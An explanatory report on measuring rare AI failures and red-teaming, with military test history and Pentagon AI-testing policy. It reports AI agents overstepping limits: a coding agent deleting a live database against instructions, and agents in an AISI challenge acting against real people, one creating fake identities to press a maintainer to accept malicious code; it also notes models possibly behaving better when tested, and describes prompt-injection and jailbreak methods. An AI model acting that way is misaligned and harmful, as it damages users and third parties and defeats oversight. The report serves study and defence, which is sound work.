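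Latency of harm, the time between a failure and when its harm becomes visible, has a similar effect to a slower rollback. Some harms, such as those from certain hip implants, take years to show. If the harm in the example took 30 days to appear, the 1% rollout would cause about 360 failures and the full release about 31,050. But the smaller figure assumes that the developer stays at 1% until the reports arrive. If the developer saw no problem in the first week and then released the version to everyone, there would be about 29,000 failures, almost as many as with a full release from the start.

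### Oversampling risky cases

Developers can sometimes estimate how often a rare failure occurs without waiting for it to happen in normal use. In one method, importance sampling, they test risky cases more often than those cases occur in use and then correct the estimate for the difference.

Suppose 1% of questions to an airline's chatbot concern bereavement fares, the chatbot gets one in 1,000 of these wrong, and it makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. In a random sample of 10,000 questions, a tester would expect to see 0.1 failures. If the tester instead made half of the sample bereavement questions, they would expect to see five. Bereavement questions are 50 times as common in this test as in use, so to estimate the overall rate, the tester counts each failure as one-fiftieth of a failure. Five failures then count as 0.1 in 10,000, which matches the true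 rate of one in 100,000.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Plain sampling would need about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. But the failures clustered around certain values. In one juggling problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers' program used early failures to choose which values to test more often, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision. The gain fell to as little as fourfold when failures were less concentrated. The researchers also left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to analyse. Unlike conversations with a chatbot, their problems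 had known answers and a complete list of possible inputs.

A model can also give different answers to the same question, so a request that looks safe after one try may not be. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help with 1.6% of the requests when judged only on its most predictable answer to each. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given harmful help at least once for 74% of them.

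To estimate the probability of such rare answers with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. An answer that the unsafe version was 100 times as likely to write counted as one-hundredth of an answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10–20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and uses another model to judge harm, which sometimes makes mistakes. The experiments covered only single questions and models that do not reason before answering. Estimates far below one in 10,000 are less certain because the plain samples used for comparison contained only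 10,000 answers per request.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million. The chance rose to 28% when another model reworded the request without trying to trick Llama. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how often users will encounter harmful answers.

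Oversampling only works if the tester can find some cases that fail. Wu and Hilton (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024) tested very small models on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew the true rates from running each model on about four billion random inputs. When each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, searching for risky inputs generally worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026) note that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that triggers them, and the estimate falls to zero. They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for catastrophic failures, since underestimates can hide real failures. Such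 a method leads to more false alarms and wasted checks.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach uses the riskiest cases in a small test to predict the riskiest case in a much larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the chance that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not done so yet. If these chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with a high p, so the researchers forecast how high it will get:

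1. They estimate p for every test query and keep the ten highest values.
2. They convert each value to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. They plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. They extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

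The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, and it holds only if the highest values follow a regular pattern. In tests of requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all the sizes they tried. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

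An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but the forecast can still help a developer anticipate a behaviour that has not appeared in testing. It relies on only ten values, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate. The researchers checked it on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Most of the misuse experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, not the chance of any harmful answer. The researchers also assumed that users would send the same mix of queries as in the test. That assumption is least likely to hold for deliberate misuse, because attackers adapt their requests to the model.

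Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of harmful answers in general, rather than the risk of one fixed sentence. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the highest risk among the other 70% fairly accurately. However, they split the requests at random, so most of the 70% closely resembled requests in the 30%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict the risk from a new kind of request.

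Outsiders without access to a model's weights or its users' conversations can still estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs on prompts they supply themselves. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts by a random procedure and moved step by step towards those that produced more extreme answers. They multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get the overall probability. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write far too much. The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, but Eshra and colleagues say they do not show how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

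Williams and colleagues suggest adding oversampling to OpenAI's replay tests so that a sample of past conversations could reveal rarer failures. They note that the tests would still miss a failure caused by a new ability if the old conversations never prompt the model to use it.

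## Red-team exercises

Oversampling only helps a tester who already knows roughly which cases are risky. Testers can find those cases through red-team exercises, in which they deliberately try to make the system fail. If the system answers one question correctly, the tester can change a detail and try again.

A benchmark gives every system the same inputs and scores the answers the same way. Anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't let testers follow up a promising error. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. Testers might find that an outsider could read an airline's bookings, but they would normally ignore a wrong answer about fares. A bug bounty is an open offer to pay outsiders for the faults they report, usually in a product that people already use. AI red-teaming borrows from security testing but has a wider aim, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do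 For You* (2025) describes as covering a system's entire "harm surface".

Confusing these tests leads to bad comparisons. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* discusses two published results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 out of 1 on a benchmark of resistance to known attacks. Against Anthropic's browser agent without its safeguards, an attacker that adapted to the agent's responses succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. These results can't show which product is safer because the tests were different. The labels also overlap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty on agent software in commercial use as a red-teaming challenge.

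### From scope to retest

The organisers first decide which failures count and what the testers may do, but many later readers never learn what they decided. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 works on AI red-teaming, some of which published the testers' full instructions while others did not describe them at all. If a report doesn't mention a failure, a reader who hasn't seen the instructions cannot tell whether the testers looked for it. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, kept Anthropic's instructions open-ended to encourage creativity. Their models were trained partly on computer code, but none of the 38,961 attacks they collected asked for a harmful program. Organisers can also spoil an exercise by restraining the attackers once they start winning, a complaint made about the US military's Millennium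 Challenge war game in 2002.

Next, the organisers decide how much access to give testers. They may offer only the public chat window, or they may also let testers see the system's hidden instructions or work with its safety filters turned off. More access speeds up the search for failures, but it can turn up some that no member of the public could cause.

The search is mostly trial and error. Ganguli's testers held short conversations and received two replies at every turn, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. They picked the more harmful one and carried on. Programs can also search for failures, and 190 of the 228 works in the 2026 review used them. How organisers pay testers affects what the testers look for. Ganguli's team paid most testers for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template for insults.

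Reviewers can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 attacks from Ganguli's study on a five-point scale, agreement among them and the original testers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. Later exercises have defined success more narrowly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) usually counted an attack as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken a specified harmful action and a model judged that the agent's reply had concealed it. This method is more consistent, but it misses attacks that cause other kinds of damage.

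When testers find a flaw, the developer repairs the system and the testers try again. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) passes its findings to the companies, which "try to fix it, report something back to us", its red team leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse exposed dozens of vulnerabilities.

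A retest has to repeat each attack several times. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed although nobody had repaired anything. If an attack works half the time, three retries will all fail one time in eight. The testers also need new attacks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested well-known published techniques on newer models, and all 40 attempts failed, though one of the techniques had reportedly succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o. This shows that the newer models resist those techniques, but attackers who adapt have beaten defences that had stopped every attack in a test.

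### Three large exercises

Ganguli and colleagues were unusually open about their methods, though their study is now mainly of historical interest. They recruited 324 American crowdworkers to attack models at three sizes and four levels of safety treatment. Models trained on human preferences became harder to break as they grew, while the others showed no such trend. Models that drafted 16 replies and offered only the two least harmful were the hardest to break, though often because they were evasive. The testers thought about 35% of their attacks had succeeded.

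About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's red-team dataset. Anthropic's own staff, testing the models informally, found a class of successful attacks missing from the data. Even tens of thousands of attempts can therefore leave large gaps if most come from a few people with similar ideas.

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger public competition with AISI's support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, for $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges ruled on each entry, and entrants could appeal to human experts. Every model failed on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

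The best evidence from 2026 is Dziemian and colleagues' study of a later Gray Swan competition, whose partners included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and several AI developers. Entrants planted instructions in material that an agent would read. The study compares models more fairly than an ordinary collection of attacks would, because entrants did not know which model they were attacking and most models faced a similar number of people. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 settings that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them.

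| Exercise | Testers | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 | About 35%, by the testers' own ratings |
| Gray Swan and AISI, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | About 1.8 million | More than 62,000 |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

The competition also showed that many models share some weaknesses. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, the weakest open model in the rerun, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer looking for weaknesses that several products share should probably start with the most robust one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests are especially useful for models that already withstand the fixed attacks in benchmarks, because real attackers keep changing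 their methods.

### What a successful attack proves

Suppose a tester gets the airline's chatbot to promise a refund against company policy. The argument that this matters to the airline runs as follows:

1. The chatbot made the promise during the test.
2. The promise is a failure.
3. The chatbot in the test works like the one that customers use.
4. Therefore the customers' chatbot can fail in this way when somebody treats it as the tester did.

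A complete log is enough to establish the first premise. The second is easy to check here because the airline has a written policy, but in other cases checking it can take expert knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that their crowdworkers could tell whether a model's instructions for making a bomb would work. The third premise is often the weakest, since the test may have used an older version, simulated tools or a system without its usual filters. If all three hold, one success proves that the failure is possible, however many attempts it took.

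A red-team exercise alone can't show how often a failure will happen in deployment. If one customer in 10,000 tries to trick a chatbot into making a false promise, and 5% of those who try succeed, there will be five false promises per million customers. If one in 100 tries, there will be 500. The exercise can estimate only the 5% success rate, and only if real cheats are about as skilled as the testers and know as much about the system.

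Even that figure depends on what the organisers count. In the 2025 competition, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, but the paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7% because it defines the rate by user session. Dziemian and colleagues gave entrants information that a real attacker would have to discover, including the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action to cause. They therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and say they do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world. "Upper bound" may be too strong, because the averages include thousands of attempts by less capable entrants, and a skilled attacker who reuses what works could do much better.

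A successful attack is also poor evidence that the system will fail when nobody attacks it. Moffatt got the wrong answer about bereavement fares without trying to trick anyone. A chatbot could give that answer to every honest customer and still resist every attempt to extract a fraudulent refund, or the reverse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that real users often behave in ways developers did not expect and can expose faults without meaning to.

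### What a failed attack proves

If the testers do not break the system, either it is robust or they were not good enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to weigh these explanations. Let q₁ be the chance that the exercise would break an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it would break an acceptably safe one. After an unsuccessful exercise:

odds that the system is unsafe = odds before the exercise × (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

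Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before a red-team exercise, and the testers fail to break it. If they break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, the probability that this system is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. With weak testers who break 20% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, it drops only to 47%. Results from very strong testers can be uninformative too. If they break 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, the probability drops only to 40%.

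These percentages are illustrative, and real exercises rarely provide them. To estimate q₁, the organisers need what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. If the testers cannot break that model either, their failure to break the new one is very little evidence that it lacks the weakness. According to Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, AI developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers break them. The estimate of q₁ will be too high if the new model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than the control did.

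Counting each message as a separate trial can make an unsuccessful red-team exercise look more reassuring than it is. Suppose an expert sends 100 messages without success, basing each on the reply to the last. If these were 100 independent trials, the rule of three would give a 95% confidence upper bound of 3% on the success rate. But Kaur argues that the whole campaign is a single trial, because the messages all depend on one person's line of attack. With one trial, the upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 95%. Five failed campaigns by different people, each starting afresh, would lower it to 45%.

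More time might also have changed the result. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes against every model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that entrants were running out of weaknesses to find. At the 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5, an exercise that stopped after 200 independent attempts would have a 37% chance of finding nothing. Willison (2026) similarly argues that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still defeat an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts by the public.

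Expert testers eventually break almost every system, so the effort they need is often more informative than whether they succeed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that every system remained vulnerable, but that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had grown about 40-fold between model generations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months for some models. Testers needed five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content.

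Red teams can also express an attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the research organisation FAR.AI's tests of four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no general method of breaking either for less than an estimated $14,000. A developer can compare this figure with an attacker's likely budget. It would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group, and the cost could fall to almost nothing once somebody publishes a working method.

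### Comparing findings with failures in use

The most useful evidence would come from checking a released system's logs to see which failures found in a red-team exercise later occurred, and how often. No developer or institute appears to have published such a study, and the available comparisons are much less direct.

The closest work is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which collected 487 public records of AI agents' failures and weaknesses. Of these, 285 were research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, only five of which involved actual harm. Another 92 were failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused harm. In one, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

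The contrast does not show that the weaknesses testers find are mostly harmless. The registry may list a later attack separately from the original discovery, and some weaknesses may have caused no harm because the developer fixed them after the report. Failures without an attacker probably attract attention mainly when they hurt someone. Like most incident databases, the registry does not record how often people used the systems. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

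They have stronger evidence about what attack tests miss. They found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark depended on an attacker's instructions, so none could have revealed a failure like Replit's. To find such failures, they suggest varying an agent's workload and permissions without adding hostile material, which any red team could do if its scope allowed it.

Researchers also know little about how closely testers' attacks resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found that the hostile prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The hostile prompts might still resemble real attackers' messages, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such messages to compare them with.

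In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied more than two million conversations, including logs from red-team events at the hacker convention DEF CON. Attempts at misuse were hardly more complex than ordinary conversation, which suggests that most people may not try elaborate attacks. However, they identified misuse by a score for toxic language, so they would have classed a polite and cunning attack as normal.

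Deliberately difficult prompts seem to be a poor guide to how often a known failure occurs. Williams and colleagues generally got better forecasts by replaying real conversations.

### Harm from the exercise itself

Red-teaming spares customers but can harm the testers, who may spend hours reading violent or abusive text. Ganguli and colleagues warned testers in advance and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it. They also had a group chat for support and an optional survey about their mood. Most reported little distress, and some enjoyed the work. These results are encouraging, but people who found the work upsetting may have left or ignored the survey, and the results are weak evidence about specialists who do this for years.

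Leaked red-team findings can be dangerous because criminals can use a working attack until the developer fixes the weakness. Ganguli and colleagues published their whole dataset after filtering out possible personal details, though they acknowledged that someone could use it to train a more harmful model. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all against Qwen and none effective on the closed models. They gave the full set to AISI and CAISI, and each developer received the attacks on its own models. When AISI's testers got one system to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home, The New York Times agreed not to name it. But when findings are kept secret, outsiders cannot check them, and other developers may leave the same weakness in place.

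Agents can also do damage outside the test. In July 2026 AISI gave agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs the agents took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The challenge tested the models' abilities rather than their resistance to attack, but a red team that gives an agent the same freedom runs the same risk.

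AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it. The activity began on 25 July. A general security alarm revealed it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding monitors that can block an agent during a run, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

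## Military trials

Armed forces tested equipment against people playing the enemy long before AI developers took up red-teaming. In several cases, a later war showed what the tests had missed.

### Four kinds of trial

AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation* explains that a developmental test checks whether equipment meets its technical specification. Engineers might measure how far a gun shoots. An operational test checks whether ordinary troops can fight with the gun. In a live-fire test, testers either shoot at a vehicle with the weapons an enemy would use, to see what happens to it and its crew, or fire a new weapon at a realistic target to measure the damage. In a war game, people command opposing sides, and computers often work out the results of their moves. A war game can show how commanders respond to surprise, but the organisers have to assume how well each weapon works.

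Congress sets the rules for operational tests of major weapons in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code. The tests must take place in the field under realistic combat conditions, to find out whether the weapon would work for "typical military users". A computer simulation alone does not count. The law also provides for a small first production run, partly to supply production-like equipment for the tests.

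The evaluator must be independent. The manufacturer's employees may help conduct the test only in jobs they would also do in combat. A Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the plan, decides how many copies of the weapon the test needs, and sends Congress the same report that the Secretary of Defense receives. Full production can begin once the test is complete and Congress has the report, even if the weapon failed. The department can also put a weapon into use before then, but the Director must then report as soon as practicable.

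### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is the clearest case of deployment serving as a test. The torpedo had three serious faults when American submarines took it to war in December 1941, and the Navy needed 21 months to identify and correct them all. Clay Blair, a historian who had served in submarines, describes this in detail in *Silent Victory* (1975).

The torpedo carried a secret magnetic exploder that was supposed to sense how a ship's steel hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field and go off beneath the keel, where an explosion does the most damage. In 1926 the Navy fired two older torpedoes with an early version of the exploder at a disused submarine. One passed underneath without exploding, and the other sank the target. One success in two shots is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, at 95% confidence.

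The Navy never repeated the live test before the war, mainly to save money. A torpedo cost about $10,000. In the early 1930s the Chief of Naval Operations offered an old destroyer, already due to be scrapped, as a target. But he banned live warheads and wanted the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, to pay for refloating the ship if a torpedo hit it by mistake. The Bureau turned the offer down.

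The torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, which designed, built and tested the Mark 14, therefore relied on practice shots. It used practice heads that were lighter than real warheads so that the torpedoes would float and staff could recover them. With a real warhead, the torpedo ran deeper. The station's depth recorder should have caught other errors in depth, but the flow of water distorted its reading in the same way as that of the torpedo's own depth gauge, so the two wrong readings matched.

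In combat, torpedoes passed under enemy ships or exploded early, and crews could not tell why. The submarine Sargo fired 13 on its first war patrol without sinking anything. The Bureau blamed the crews. In June 1942 Charles Lockwood, the admiral in charge of submarines in Western Australia, had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net. The first, set to run at 10 feet, cut the net at 25. On average the torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep. The Bureau disputed Lockwood's method but accepted in August that the torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep.

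Correcting the depth made the second fault easier to see. The magnetic exploder often went off before the torpedo reached the ship, and from a distance crews could mistake this for a hit. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarine crews to disconnect it. They then relied on a simpler exploder meant to fire when the torpedo struck the hull.

That exploder was faulty too. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa stopped a large Japanese ship, the Tonan Maru No. 3, and fired nine more torpedoes at its side from close range, but none exploded. The captain kept his last torpedo so that the base could examine it.

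Lockwood, by then at Pearl Harbor, had a submarine fire three torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. Two exploded, and divers recovered the third. His staff then dropped dummy warheads fitted with real exploders 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven out of ten exploders failed when they struck squarely. At 45 degrees the failure rate was about half as high, and at a shallower angle the exploders worked. The designers had taken the mechanism from a slower torpedo, and the force of a square hit at higher speed jammed the firing pin. Crews had learned to aim for square hits, which were the most likely to fail. Corrected torpedoes went to sea at the end of September.

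Combat revealed that something was wrong with the torpedoes, but it was a poor way to find the cause. A torpedo that did no damage might have missed, run too deep or failed to explode. As long as many ran too deep, few struck a hull and tested the contact exploder. Lockwood separated the causes by firing torpedoes through a net and at a cliff, and by dropping dummy warheads from a crane. The Navy could have run all of these tests before the war.

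### Sergeant York and the Bradley

Congress created the Director's office in 1983. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) attributes this partly to malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and to the test failures of the Sergeant York, an armoured anti-aircraft vehicle with two radar-guided guns. The Army started buying the Sergeant York before finishing its development, and the decisive tests took place only in 1985. In California, crews defended ground troops against real aircraft in mock combat, and instruments scored the simulated shots. In New Mexico, crews fired live ammunition at drones.

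The first Director, John Krings, concluded that the gun did not protect the troops adequately. The newest Soviet helicopters could also launch missiles from beyond the gun's range. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

Critics had complained that the drones flew predictable courses and carried reflectors that made them easier for the radar to find. They also objected that safety officers had blown up some drones by remote control. The Army replied that the gun had already damaged those drones. Any help the gun got makes its overall failure more convincing, since real aircraft would have been harder to hit. If the gun had passed, that help would have left the result in doubt.

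James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, disagreed with the Army over how to test the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. He wanted to fire Soviet weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and live ammunition, as they would be in battle. In *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), his own account, he accuses the Army of filling fuel tanks with water, storing dummy ammunition and using weaker rockets. The Army argued that engineers learn little from a burnt-out vehicle about how the damage began, and that separate tests of armour, fuel and ammunition would yield more data from each expensive vehicle.

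The Army's argument about finding causes had merit. But burning fuel and exploding ammunition were likely to kill much of the crew, so a test without them could not estimate casualties. The tests the Army eventually ran showed that anti-tank weapons easily pierced the armour and that stored ammunition made a hit much more dangerous. The Army added armour and internal liners to catch fragments, and moved some of the ammunition.

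In 1986 Congress required realistic live-fire testing before a military vehicle could go into full production. The vehicle must carry the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would carry in combat, and testers must use weapons like those it would face. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test if it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", but must tell Congress how the department will assess the vehicle instead.

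### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command, then responsible for developing new ways for the services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge in July and August 2002. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, with real troops in some places and simulated forces in others. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf.

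The American side expected to learn a lot by intercepting the enemy's communications, but Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier and signaled to aircraft with lights. After the American fleet arrived and its commanders issued an ultimatum, he attacked first, with a large salvo of cruise missiles followed by swarms of small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

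The organisers paused the game, restored the ships and carried on. According to Van Riper, they then made him switch on air-defence radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and barred him from attacking aircraft bringing in troops. He stepped down as commander when he discovered that his staff were receiving instructions that overrode his, and the American side went on to win.

General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, defended the restart. The exercise was meant to test many ideas, and thousands of troops had only a few days to rehearse landings and parachute drops. Sending them home after the first attack would have wasted most of the money. Other defenders argued that the simulation had placed the fleet unrealistically close to shore and underrated its defences. Van Riper objected mainly to what came afterwards, because he expected the command to claim that it had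 proved its ideas against a free opponent. In its own report, released years later, the command admitted that the opposing force's play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

The restart seems legitimate to me only as a way to get on with the rehearsals.

 

A win under those constraints could show that units were able to carry out a landing, but not that the landing would succeed against an enemy free to prevent it. The sinking of the fleet, like a successful red-team attack, shows at most that such a defeat is possible, and only if the simulated ships resembled real ones.

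### The Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but no one was hurt.

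In the first case the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria, based on missiles from around the world, were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was working without its full communications equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats, with little on spotting false alarms.

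Patriot tests had focused on whether the system could hit incoming missiles, but friendly aircraft far outnumbered those missiles over Iraq. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. A test range with a few targets and hardly any friendly traffic could not reproduce that mix. The Board noted, however, that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

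Adding ordinary flights to a test would have been an inefficient remedy. Two losses occurred in 41,000 sorties, and at that rate a trial with 1,000 typical sorties would have had roughly a 5% chance of producing a loss. Testers would have done better to stage the dangerous combination, with a fast aircraft descending towards a battery that had no working identification signal or link to headquarters.

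### Testing military AI

Current US guidance covers some of the weaknesses that the Patriot exposed. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out operational and live-fire testing for AI-enabled systems. Testers must assess whether users can predict what a system will do, and whether they notice and respond when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also keep test data that the developers never see, and this data must represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs.

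Live-fire testing under the manual includes attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting the data it learns from or giving it inputs designed to fool it. Testing continues after troops receive the system. Testers must detect changes in the incoming data and support ways to return to an earlier version if performance gets worse. A separate guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) recommends adversarial and continuous testing during the development of autonomous systems.

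The 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The plan was to add them once test methods had matured. The manual therefore excludes chatbots and the agents built on them, which the Pentagon has since moved to adopt quickly. In an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He listed testing among the "blockers" to eliminate and set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The manual is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive it. The operational test required by statute applies to major weapons programmes, which probably would not include a general-purpose chatbot.

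Hegseth argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants troops to try AI tools, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him describing barriers such as testing as "operational risks". Software is quicker to correct than a torpedo, and delay can lead to deaths in a war. But the Mark 14's users also reported failures promptly, and the repairs took 21 months, largely because the Bureau did not believe them. Quick feedback is useful only if somebody has the staff and authority to investigate it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February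 2026.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended its contractor support. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel before the order, while Warren's office lists 126 authorised civilian posts.

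The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the order's effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its breakdown of the testing office's authorised civilian posts adds up to 89 before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026, so the testing office has recovered some of its capacity. The number of programmes the testing office oversees also fell.

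| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, from GAO's breakdown | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes overseen | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

On these figures, programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly six, then fell to just under four if the list stayed at 173. The comparison leaves out the lost contractors and counts authorised posts, some of which may be vacant.

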